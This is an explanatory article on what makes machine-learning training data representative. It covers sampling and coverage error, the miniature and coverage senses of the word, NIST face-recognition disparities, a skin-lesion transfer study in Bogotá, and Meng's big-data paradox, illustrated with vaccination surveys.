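# Making training data representative of the population a model describes

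## What does it mean for training data to be representative?

Training data are the examples that developers use to build a machine-learning model. A program processes thousands or millions of examples and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit them. In supervised learning, the most common approach, each example has a label, which is the answer the model should give. A photograph of a mole might be labeled "benign" or "malignant", and a loan application might be labeled with whether the borrower repaid. The finished model is then used on people and cases outside the examples. Loosely speaking, training data are representative when what holds in the examples also holds for those people and cases. But the word "representative" has had several incompatible meanings for more than a century, and a dataset can satisfy one of them while failing another.

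Developers measure how well a model works by comparing its outputs with the known answers for labelled examples kept out of training, called test data. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) likens training data to a student's study guide and validation data, another portion, to practice tests. Developers look at validation results while they are still adjusting the model, so they need separate test data for the final measurement. The training, validation and test data usually come from one collection. Testing will then reveal a model that has merely memorised its training data, but it cannot reveal a gap in the collection, because the test data have the same gap. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, therefore warn about the word "generalise", because a model can generalise well to the held-back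 part of a dataset and badly to the place where people use it.

### From a population to a labelled dataset

Survey statisticians have long classified the ways a sample can go wrong, and their total survey error framework applies to training data with little change. Suppose a developer wants a model that sorts skin lesions for everyone in a country who might show a doctor a mole. Those people are the target population, the people or cases that the model should describe or serve. Nobody has a list of them, so the developer uses the image archives of three city clinics. The archives are the sampling frame, the list or source that the examples come from. People who never visit those clinics have no chance of entering the dataset. Statisticians call this mismatch coverage error. *TED-On* (2019), a study of errors in data from online platforms, points out that this error exists before anyone draws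 a sample.

The developer draws a sample of 5,000 patients from the archives. Even a random sample will, by chance, contain slightly too many patients of one kind or another. This is sampling error, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A poll's margin of error captures only this error, according to *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for correcting skewed samples. Some patients then refuse consent, and if they differ from those who agree, the dataset has nonresponse error. Coverage gaps and refusals both lead to selection bias when the chance of entering the dataset depends on the thing under study, as it would if people with alarming moles were more likely to travel to a city clinic.

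Errors can also enter at the last step, labelling. A dermatologist may misread an image, or a laboratory may have examined only the suspicious lesions, so that those labelled "benign" were often never tested. This is measurement error, in which the dataset includes the right people but records wrong information about them. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) explains that, for prediction, the errors in the training data should resemble those in the data the model will receive in use. Sharp clinic photographs may therefore be poor training data for a phone app whose users send in blurred ones.

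It can be hard to tell which step in collecting data made a sample unrepresentative, even long afterwards. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* polled more than 10 million people, received 2.4 million answers and predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt with 57% of the vote. Roosevelt won with 62%. Textbooks attribute the error to the sampling frame, which relied on telephone books and car registrations and so over-represented wealthy people. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, notes that a later historical analysis disputes this and attributes the error to the people who did not reply.

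Real datasets also tend to have more links than this. Lefeuvre, Combemale and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories*, describe a study of active open-source software. The researchers start from Software Heritage, a public archive of code, and keep the projects with changes after 1 January 2023. They divide these into projects with fewer than five contributors and projects with more, then draw 10,000 at random from each set. Every intermediate set is a sample of the one before it and a frame for the one after. Statistics can support generalizing from the final 20,000 projects to the archive, but not from the archive to all software, because private and commercial code never had a chance of selection. The researcher has to justify that second step from knowledge of the subject.

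### What "representative" has meant

In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed that governments could study part of a population instead of counting everyone. Some members of the International Statistical Institute thought the idea dangerous. Kiær wanted a sample to be chosen by a fair procedure, free of personal preference, and to be a miniature of the population. Zhao explains that these aims can conflict, since a random sample may still have different proportions from the population. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper persuaded most statisticians to favour the procedure. Chasalow and Levy point out that once "representative" describes the method, a sample whose proportions deliberately differ from the population's can qualify, provided that the statistician knows each member's chance of selection and corrects for it.

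Elsewhere, writers continued to use "representative" loosely. Kruskal and Mosteller (1979) began a four-paper series on the term with *Representative sampling* and finished it in 1980. They found six uses: unsupported praise for the data, the absence of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, coverage of the population's variety, and a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer describes later.

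The two meanings of "representative" that conflict most often for training data are the miniature and coverage. A miniature sample has the same group shares as the target population, where a group is any part of the population that shares an attribute such as age, skin colour, dialect, hospital or camera type. A coverage sample has enough examples of every relevant group, even if the shares no longer match. Chasalow and Levy call "representative" a suitcase word because it packs so many meanings together, and they find the same conflict in the phrase "representation bias". Some writers use that phrase for a sample with the wrong proportions, while others use it for a sample with the right proportions but too few members of a small group for a model to work well on them. Fixing one of these problems can create the other. The phrase "sufficiently representative" in the European Union's AI Act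 is similarly unclear about which sense applies.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, reviewed 140 papers that introduced datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. At one conference, 61% of the papers appealed to coverage and 14% to a miniature. At the other, 84% appealed to coverage and 31% to a miniature. Twelve papers simply asserted that their data were representative.

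They also compared the two kinds of sample using income records for 195,665 people in California from a US census survey. They fitted linear models that predict income from nine facts such as age, education and race. One model used a miniature sample of 31,306 people, and another used a coverage sample of the same size, which favoured people with unusual combinations of traits. On other Californians, the coverage model's squared error was about 5% higher than the miniature model's. Across the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model did better in 41 of 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%. These effects are small and come from a very simple kind of model, but their direction is plausible. A miniature fits the proportions of one place, and that advantage disappears under distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on.

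Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard conclude that a sample can be representative only for a particular purpose, not in general. This view seems right, and it is compatible with both the miniature and the coverage sample, as long as people say which one they need. Zhao gives an example from psychology, where most samples consist of undergraduates. Students are a fair stand-in for everyone only if the behaviour under study does not vary with culture or class. This view makes reusing data harder, because a dataset that was representative for one question may not be for the next.

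In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) propose judging representativeness by a model's predictions rather than its dataset. They trained five image-recognition networks on HAM10000, a standard collection of skin-lesion images from Austria and Australia in which darker skin accounts for about 5%. They suggest that this share may reflect the source population, though the match is loose because the 22-to-1 ratio they cite comes from melanoma rates. When tested on 167 images from Bogotá, all five networks detected malignant lesions less reliably on darker skin. The test set is small, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model will work equally well for every group because its training data mirrors the population. The new term is harder to justify, since "disaggregated evaluation", which means measuring a model's performance separately for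 each group, already describes most of what they did.

### One population, two samples

A group's prevalence is its share of the target population, and its allocation is its share of the dataset. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) write γ for prevalence and α for allocation, so a group with 100 of 1,000 examples has α = 0.1. In a miniature sample, α equals γ for every group. When they differ, an analyst can weight each example by its group's γ/α so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population.

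If a population is split 90/10 between two groups and a dataset will have 1,000 examples, a miniature sample has 900 people from the larger group and 100 from the smaller. An even sample has 500 from each.

*Estimating an average.* Suppose that 20% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller have some illness. The true overall rate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22%. Apart from chance error, the plain average is 22% in the miniature sample and 30% in the even sample. Weighting corrects the even sample's estimate to 22% by counting each person from the larger group as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 people and each person from the smaller group as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The miniature sample is still better for this job because its estimate is more precise. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 1.3 percentage points for the miniature sample and 1.6 for the weighted even sample.

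*Training a model for everyone.* The two samples are much closer for this purpose. Assume that both groups are equally hard to learn and that a group's avoidable error is 1 divided by its number of examples, in some unit. The average avoidable error over the whole population is then 0.9/900 + 0.1/100 = 0.002 with the miniature sample and 0.9/500 + 0.1/500 = 0.002 with the even sample. But under the miniature sample, members of the smaller group face nine times the avoidable error of everyone else. By a formula that Rolf and colleagues derive, the average error is lowest, at 0.0016, when the smaller group makes up 250 of the 1,000 examples.

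That assumption about learning is optimistic. If error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, which is close to what Rolf and colleagues measured on one set of photographs, the miniature sample's average error is about a tenth lower than the even one's, and the number of examples from the smaller group that minimizes average error drops to about 190. In that set of photographs, animals made up 10% of the target population and vehicles the rest. The average error rose sharply only when the animals' share of the training data fell below 10% or went above 80%. Between those shares it barely changed, although the separate errors for animals and vehicles changed considerably. The choice between 900/100 and 500/500 therefore mostly affects how the errors are divided between the two groups.

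The even sample is much better for testing the model on the smaller group. If the model's true accuracy on that group is 80%, a test on the 100 members in the miniature sample has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, while a test on the 500 in the even sample has one of about 3.5. If a developer has to take training and test data from the same thousand people, holding back a fifth of the miniature sample for testing leaves only 20 people from the smaller group and a margin of more than 17 points.

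The overall score on the even sample can misrepresent a model's accuracy in the population. A model that is right for 95% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller scores 85% on the even sample, but it would be right for 93% of the population. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) advises researchers who enrich a dataset with rare cases to report those cases separately, and not to treat the overall score as a figure for the general population unless they have accounted for prevalence.

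### What a head count leaves out

The arithmetic above treats a group as uniform and countable. Rolf and colleagues themselves call such counts an "imperfect proxy" for representation. One reason is that the labels may be worse for some groups than for others. If annotators systematically misjudge a dialect, more examples of it will only reinforce the misjudgement in the model.

A sample can also match the population on each trait separately without matching it on combinations of traits. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), which proposes a measure of how well a survey sample matches a population, makes this point about demographic quotas. A sample can be half women and half over fifty, exactly like its population, and contain no woman over fifty. Matching the combinations quickly requires a large sample. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard crossed three age bands with two sexes and nine racial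 categories and got 54 cells, so an evenly spread sample of 1,000 would have fewer than 19 people in each. Chasalow and Levy cite a Borges story, "The Congress", in which a society tries to assemble delegates for all of humanity and discovers that it would have to include the whole world.

Measuring representativeness also requires choosing categories. In *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science*, Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2025) compared the world population with the participants in genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants associated with diseases. People of European ancestry made up 87.0% of participants but about 9.0% of the world population, while people of African ancestry made up 1.1% of participants and 15.5% of the population. Gaps that large would remain under any sensible relabelling. But to calculate them, the team had to combine the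 inconsistent labels of many studies into ten broad groups, one of them "South Asian/Other Asian". A dataset could include the right share of that group but draw all of its members from one city. *Population Fidelity* (2026), which compares survey answers from language models with those of people, cautions that demographic categories do not fully characterise anyone's attitudes or behaviour.

The choice of categories sometimes determines who is included at all. For *Middletown*, their 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, Robert and Helen Lynd looked for a city as representative as possible of American life. They then left Muncie's Black residents out of the results, as Chasalow and Levy recount.

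For many models, the relevant groups are made up of things other than people, such as data sources or code repositories. A medical dataset can match a country's patients by age and sex and still come from one hospital with one make of camera. In software research, the groups may be large and small code repositories, and Lefeuvre and colleagues stress that a sample can be representative on one such criterion but not on another. Rolf and colleagues treated data sources as groups in a public collection of skin-lesion images contributed by several studies. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. When they removed it, the model became better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in images from the other studies. Its score rose from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

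## What goes wrong when a dataset under-represents a group?

A model can serve a small group badly for several reasons. It may have had too few examples of the group to learn from. It may have had plenty, but the developer fitted one pattern to everyone and the group's pattern is different. Or the model's scores may be good enough, but the cut-off that turns a score into a decision suits only the majority. Test data that also under-represents the group will hide all of these failures, and people who get poor service may stop supplying the data that would reveal them. Each problem has a different remedy, so the cause matters, but most published audits show that a group fares worse without showing why.

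### Too few examples, or a different pattern

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error across all the examples. If a group supplies 1% of them, the model can get most of that group wrong and still have a low total error. If the group has only a few dozen examples, it is also hard to distinguish its real pattern from coincidence. In the extreme case, the pattern never appears in the data. Morales-Forero and colleagues point out that HAM10000, the collection of skin-lesion images on which they trained their networks, omits types of lesion that are common in darker skin, so no network can learn those types from it.

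The remedy for such a shortage is, at least in principle, to collect more data. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) summarises an argument by Chen and colleagues that developers should do this, rather than put constraints on the model, when small samples cause unfairness.

More data with the same split between groups does not help when one model has to fit two patterns. Suppose each extra unit of a blood marker raises the risk of a disease by 3 percentage points in the larger group and by 1 point in the smaller, and marker levels are spread alike in both. A developer fits a single straight line to a dataset with a 90/10 split. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, gives a slope of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and ten times as much data with the same split would give the same slope. That slope is off by 0.2 for the larger group and by 1.8 for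 the smaller. Because the second difference is nine times the first, the smaller group's average avoidable squared error is 81 times the larger group's.

An even split gives a slope of 2, which is off by 1 for everyone. This equalizes the two groups' errors but nearly triples the average avoidable error across the population (from 0.36 to 1, in the same units). The solution is a model that can use a different slope for each group. This requires data that record the group or a proxy for it, and enough examples from the smaller group to estimate its slope. Large neural networks can often learn such differences when the image or text reveals the group, so this problem is probably worst in simple models and where the input doesn't indicate the group.

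### One threshold for everyone

The best public measurements of what a shared threshold does come from face recognition, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests algorithms that developers submit. An algorithm compares two photographs and produces a similarity score. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a miss occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

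NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, explains that a system normally has one threshold because it cannot reconfigure itself according to who is in the photograph. Customers often use the threshold the developer recommends. The developer often chose it in internal trials, and the people in those trials may differ from the people the system is later used on.

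The resulting differences can be large. For one algorithm, NIST set the threshold to allow about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. At that setting, the algorithm wrongly matched photographs of different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons. For Kenyan women of 20 or younger the figure was about 1 in 200, and for Nigerian women over 65 it was 1 in 72. In each case, the two people compared shared a country, sex and age band. The photographs were good, so poor image quality cannot explain the gap.

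A police or border system compares each face with a whole database, so even a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 can produce frequent false alarms. NIST gives a made-up example with a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false-match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women, 1 in 10 million between two men, and zero between a woman and a man. A woman who is not in the database then has roughly a 20% chance of matching somebody who is (20,000 × 1/100,000), while a man has a 0.8% chance. Women have 25 times the false-alarm rate, although they make up only a fifth of the database. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial surveillance for five years after the company's system produced thousands of false matches.

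NIST's test of real searches uses border photographs of about 350,000 people, grouped by sex and four regions of birth. The threshold is set so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the database produce a false alarm. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, which would mean a false alarm in about 40% of searches. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

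The 200-fold figure is partly due to the makeup of the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances to produce a false match. Dividing by the ratio of those counts leaves a factor of about 60. West African women are the smallest group in the database, so their raw rate understates how poorly an algorithm tells them apart. After adjustment, NIST estimates that their false-match rate is about 60 times that of European women with one algorithm and about 4 times with another. A group's rarity in the database lowers its false-match rate, even if under-representation in the training data raises it.

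In its explanation of the search test, NIST says these gaps arise because developers did not train the algorithms on diverse data or train them to equalise false-match rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary page on the same testing programme, lists under-representation in training only as a possible cause and says that false matches come mainly from the anatomical similarity of faces. The two accounts are compatible, because an algorithm trained on few faces from a region may never have learned which features distinguish them.

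I find two pieces of evidence more informative than either statement.

The algorithms with the 200-fold and threefold gaps searched the same database with the same photographs, so the difference between them must come from how their developers built them. Although false matches are generally more common for East Asian and African faces, NIST found in 2019 that some Chinese algorithms produced more of them for European faces. Anatomy alone would not produce that reversal. Training data are the most likely explanation, but this is an inference, because NIST tests finished algorithms and does not vary their training data.

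Misses differ much less between groups and often have causes outside the training data. NIST notes that the miss rate rises when a photo under-exposes dark skin or when nobody has adjusted the camera for a very tall or very short person. Better lighting may reduce these errors more than another million training images would.

NIST advises operators to set the threshold for whichever group has the most false alarms. This protects that group but causes more misses for everyone. Some developers have reduced the disparities between groups since 2019, but Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that disparities persisted in the September 2026 results for one-to-one comparison. In age estimation from faces, a separate task, disparities are falling among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age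 estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

### Test data with the same gap

A model's overall score barely drops when it fails on a small group. If 5% of the test images show darker skin, and a network is right on 90% of the lighter-skin images and 60% of the darker-skin ones, its overall score is 88.5%. A developer could discover the problem by scoring the groups separately, but only if the data record each person's group. The HAM10000 dataset has no labels for skin type, so its users cannot make this comparison with the dataset alone.

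Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built their own test set for *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of three commercial services that classify a face as male or female, which is a different task from recognising whose face it is. The set was a coverage sample of 1,270 photographs of politicians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, balanced by gender and skin type. All three services were least accurate on darker-skinned women, according to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021). *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) reports that the highest error rate for that group was 34.7%.

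*Gender Shades* did not test whether training data with too few dark-skinned faces cause such errors, though people often cite it as proof that they do. Buolamwini and Gebru could see only the services' answers, and *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) observes that audits of this kind leave the causes uninvestigated. One of the three services was most accurate on darker-skinned men, which is hard to explain by skin colour alone. Muthukumar later concluded from experiments, described in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), that skin type has a minimal effect on the classification.

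Hair length does not seem to be the reason either. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* reports that when hair was cropped out of the photographs, classifiers stayed accurate overall and the gap between groups remained. Its evidence suggests that the gap comes from differences in the structure of lips, eyes and cheeks. If so, the training data could still be at fault for having too little variety in these features, but a count by skin colour would not measure that variety.

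Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. Within seven months of the original audit, all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate by between 5.72 and 8.3 points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the original audit had left out:

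| Company | Overall error | Error for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

The speed of the improvement makes it hard to argue that darker-skinned women's faces are too difficult to classify. The companies could have changed the training data, the threshold or the whole model, and the improvement alone doesn't show which. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that public exposure helped, but there are no earlier scores for those two companies to show how much they had improved on their own.

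### When people stop supplying data

Without an outside audit, a company may rely on data from its own users, and the users it serves poorly are more likely to leave. Suppose a company trains a dictation app on its customers' recordings, and 10% of the recordings are in one dialect. The app gets 20% of these speakers' words wrong and 5% of everyone else's. Each year 30% of the dialect's speakers stop using the app, compared with 10% of other customers, and nobody new joins. After three years the dialect makes up only 5% of the recordings, so the next model has even less of it to learn from.

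Meanwhile the app's overall error rate has dropped from 6.5% to about 5.7%, although the app has not improved for anyone. It fell because the customers with the most errors have left and are no longer counted. This is a form of selection bias, because a customer's chance of staying in the dataset depends on how well the app works for them.

The face audits do not show whether such loops are strong or weak in practice. They tested finished products at one or two points in time and did not follow the people who used them.

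### A skin-cancer test with several explanations

The test by Morales-Forero and colleagues of five networks on images from Bogotá shows how easily a real gap can be attributed to the wrong thing. The comparison covered 107 lesions on lighter skin and 58 on darker skin. The most dramatic difference was in precision, the share of lesions flagged as malignant that really are malignant. For ResNet50, one of the five networks, precision was 90% on lighter skin and 48% on darker. The published rates imply these counts:

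| ResNet50 on the Bogotá images | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions | 79 | 19 |
| Malignant lesions flagged | 70 | 15 |
| Benign lesions | 28 | 39 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 8 | 16 |
| Precision | 70 of 78 | 15 of 31 |

Low precision means that a network tends to raise false alarms. Morales-Forero and colleagues interpret it as the opposite error, a tendency to call cancers benign. ResNet50's sensitivity, the share of cancers it detected, was 89% on lighter skin and 79% on darker skin. That difference could be due to chance, since there were only 19 malignant lesions on darker skin. Another network, MobileNetV2, detected a slightly larger share of the cancers on darker skin than on lighter skin.

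Precision also depends on what share of the lesions are malignant. In these images, 74% of the lesions on lighter skin were malignant, but only 33% of those on darker skin. A network has more chances to raise false alarms when most lesions are benign. If 74% of the darker-skin lesions had also been malignant, and ResNet50 had kept its sensitivity and its rate of false alarms per benign lesion, its precision on darker skin would have been about 84%, and the gap would have shrunk from 41 percentage points to about 5.

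Patients with darker skin may well still be at some disadvantage. At ranking malignant lesions above benign ones, ResNet50 scored 0.877 on lighter skin and 0.776 on darker skin, where random guessing would score 0.5. This measure does not depend on the proportion of malignant lesions in each group. But this difference, too, could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Morales-Forero and colleagues argue that the training data must have caused the gap, since it appeared in all five networks. But all five were tested on the same images, whose unequal mix of malignant and benign lesions would lower every network's precision on darker skin.

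Four of the five networks also recognised benign lesions less well on lighter-skinned patients in Bogotá than in HAM10000's own test images, so dark skin does not account for all of their trouble there. The worst, VGG16, correctly classified 56% of benign lesions in HAM10000, 11% of those on lighter skin in Bogotá and none of those on darker skin there. Differences in cameras, clinics or types of lesion could explain the drop on lighter skin. The study is good evidence that these networks do not transfer safely to Bogotá. It is unknown whether the scarcity of dark skin in HAM10000 is the reason, since nobody retrained the networks with more images of dark skin.

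### When a well-represented group still fares worse

A model trained on equal numbers of examples from each group can still be more accurate for one group than another. The Pew Research Center trained several models to identify gender in photographs, each on equal numbers of women and men. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* reports that every one was at least somewhat more accurate for one gender. Unequal numbers cannot have caused those gaps, which is a reason for caution about attributing a model's lower accuracy for a group to that group's scarcity in the training data.

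A group's cases may be harder for a model to get right. If women's hair and make-up vary more than men's in a set of photographs, a thousand pictures will cover less of the variety among women than among men. More examples may then help, but the group will need a larger share of the dataset than it has of the population. Cases can also be hard because the input lacks the necessary information, and then extra examples help little.

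Wrong test labels can also make a model look less accurate on a group than it is. If 10% of a group's test labels are wrong, a model that is always right will score 90% on that group. Biopsies confirmed only some of the diagnoses in the Bogotá images. If doctors misdiagnose patients with darker skin more often, as Morales-Forero and colleagues suggest they do, some of a network's apparent errors could be the doctors' mistakes.

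Cameras and other sensors may also record some people less well. For example, an under-exposed photograph of a dark-skinned face has lost detail before any algorithm processes it. Collecting more under-exposed photographs for training may make a model somewhat better at handling them, but it won't restore the lost detail.

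## Why does a larger dataset not cure a biased one?

Enlarging a dataset reduces chance error but not selection bias, because new examples are usually collected in the same way as the old ones. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people in a town have a certain illness, and that the town's clinic has records of all 100 but of only a tenth of the 900 well people. An estimate from these records would put the rate of illness at 53% (100 out of 190 people), when the true rate is 10%. Clinics that kept records in this way for a population of a million would also get 53%, but with a much smaller margin of error.

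### The error of an average

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for this kind of error. For each person in the population, let G be the quantity of interest, which here is 1 if the person is ill and 0 if not. Let R be 1 if the person is in the dataset and 0 if not. The average of R is f, the share of the population in the dataset, which is 0.19 for the clinic.

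1. The dataset's average is the population average of R × G, divided by f. For the clinic, that is 0.1/0.19 = 0.526.
2. Subtracting the true average gives the error, which is (average of R × G − f × average of G)/f. The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. For the clinic, the error is (0.1 − 0.19 × 0.1)/0.19 = 0.426.
3. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f)/f).

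The result is

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between R and G, and σ is the standard deviation of G. For the clinic, this is 0.69 × 2.06 × 0.30 = 0.43.

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive when people with high values are more likely to enter the dataset, negative when they are less likely to, and zero when the value makes no difference to who enters. The second factor depends on f, the share of the population in the dataset, not on the number of people in it. This factor is very large when f is tiny and falls to zero when the dataset includes everyone. The last factor, σ, measures how much the value varies between people. If everyone had the same value, a single record would be enough. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the data were collected.

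Under random sampling, ρ is rarely exactly zero, but its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), where N is the population size. It shrinks as the population grows, just enough that a random sample of 1,000 works about as well for a country as for a city. When people choose whether to answer, ρ need not be that small.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Comparing a large academic survey with the election results gave a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and voting for Donald Trump. Meng guesses that all the polls before the election, put together, reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If the same correlation applied to all of them, their answers would estimate Trump's vote share about as accurately as a simple random sample of 400 people.

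One way to answer is to find the size of random sample that would typically be just as wrong, which is called the effective sample size. A random sample of n people has a typical squared error of about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the squared error from the formula gives

effective sample size = f/((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.01/(0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 400.

In a tied race, polls with this defect would put Trump at 47.5%. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so it would not reveal the error.

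A correlation of only −0.005 results if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answer. If the pollsters double both response rates, to 1.9% and 2.1%, the polls still put Trump at 47.5%, and the effective sample size is still 400. The correlation has grown in magnitude to about −0.007, which cancels the benefit of the larger f.

In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) found much the same thing in a survey of 60,000 people before the 2024 election, although the survey company had picked respondents to match the demographics of US adults. The 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate of Trump's vote only as accurate as one from a random sample of 19 people, while the 88 in Wyoming gave one as accurate as a random sample of 17.

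Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A larger sample has a narrower margin of error, so it is more misleading than a smaller one even when both are equally biased.

The 1936 *Literary Digest* poll was wrong by nearly 20 points, about as far off as a random sample of six people would typically be. In *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, Lusinchi (2012) uses a 1937 Gallup survey to support the explanation that nonresponse biased the poll. The survey showed that even car and telephone owners had favoured Roosevelt.

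Size does help once a dataset includes most of the population. Meng compares a government file that covers 80% of a population with a survey that contacts 1% and gets answers from 60% of those people. The file gives the more accurate average unless the correlation between being included and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as large in the file as in the survey. If the file covers only half of the population, that factor drops to about 13. Training data seldom come close to such coverage, even with billions of web pages.

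### Three surveys of vaccination

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) checks three large surveys against the truth, which is rarely possible. The surveys asked American adults in early 2021 whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the first doses that states reported.

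| Survey | Answers | Error in mid-May 2021 | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | about 8 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | about 12 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | about 140 |

The last column is σ² divided by the squared error, with σ at about 0.49. It is a rough guide, especially for Axios–Ipsos, where chance may account for much of a single error. Bradley and colleagues estimate that the Facebook survey's effective size was below 10 in April. The official count may also be somewhat wrong, but even if it were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error would still be at least 14 points.

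The smallest survey did best mainly because of how it found people. Ipsos recruits by post from a list of addresses and supplies tablets and internet access to members who have none. The Facebook survey sampled active Facebook users, and the Census Bureau could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which it had a mobile number or email address. People with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of adults but 21% of the Facebook sample, even after weighting. Education doesn't fully explain the errors, because the Census survey's estimate was corrected for education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May.

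Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos data using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. This is good evidence that recruitment mattered more than the later weighting. A small sample does not guarantee accuracy either, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys the team checked also missed the official figure.

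The pattern was similar in India. In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) found that the Facebook survey there, with about 25,000 answers a week, typically overestimated vaccination by 39 percentage points. A telephone survey with about 2,700 answers was typically off by 16.

Reinhart and Tibshirani, designers of the US Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it overestimated vaccination but deny that this made it nearly worthless. They built it to detect changes and compare places. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did on 27 March 2021, one of its worst dates, and 15,000 to 20,000 people by the summer.

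Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about changes over time. The Facebook survey had a typical effective sample size of 15 for estimating the level of vaccination in the United States, but about 10,000 for estimating the change from one week to the next, because a bias that is nearly the same in both weeks mostly cancels out.

Bradley and colleagues object that the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Both findings can be true, because small weekly errors can accumulate. The typical error in the weekly change was 0.7 points, which would add up to about 10 points over 14 weeks if it always went in the same direction. The same dataset can therefore be useful for one question and poor for another, so an effective sample size applies only to a particular question.

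### From averages to predictive models

The formula also applies to testing a model. If G is the size of the model's error on each person, then ρ is the correlation between being in the test data and being hard to predict. More test data from the same biased source gives a more precise estimate of the wrong error rate. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates this by recording labels more often for patients whose outcomes are easy to predict, or more often for those whose outcomes are hard to predict. A test set with too many easy cases makes a model look more accurate than it is, however many cases it contains.

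Training a model differs from estimating the overall rate of illness, because the model has to learn how the label depends on the inputs. Whether selection distorts that relation in the data depends on what determines which cases are included. Suppose the town in the clinic example has 200 people over 60, of whom 50 are ill, and 800 younger people, of whom 50 are also ill. The table compares three ways of keeping records.

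| Who appears to be ill | Truth | All over-60s and a tenth of younger people | All ill people and a tenth of well people | All ill people, all well over-60s and a tenth of well younger people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 25% | 25% | 77% | 25% |
| Younger | 6% | 6% | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone | 10% | 20% | 53% | 31% |

When the clinic selects by age, the overall rate is wrong but the rate within each age group is right, so a model that takes age as an input can learn the correct relation. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) gives the usual name for this situation, covariate shift, in which the chance of selection depends on the inputs but not on the label.

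The drawback is that the records include only 5 ill people under 60. A larger dataset helps here, because ten times as many records, collected in the same way, would include about 50. This works only if every kind of person has some chance of entering the dataset. If the clinic never saw anyone under 60, no amount of its data would show how common the illness is among them.

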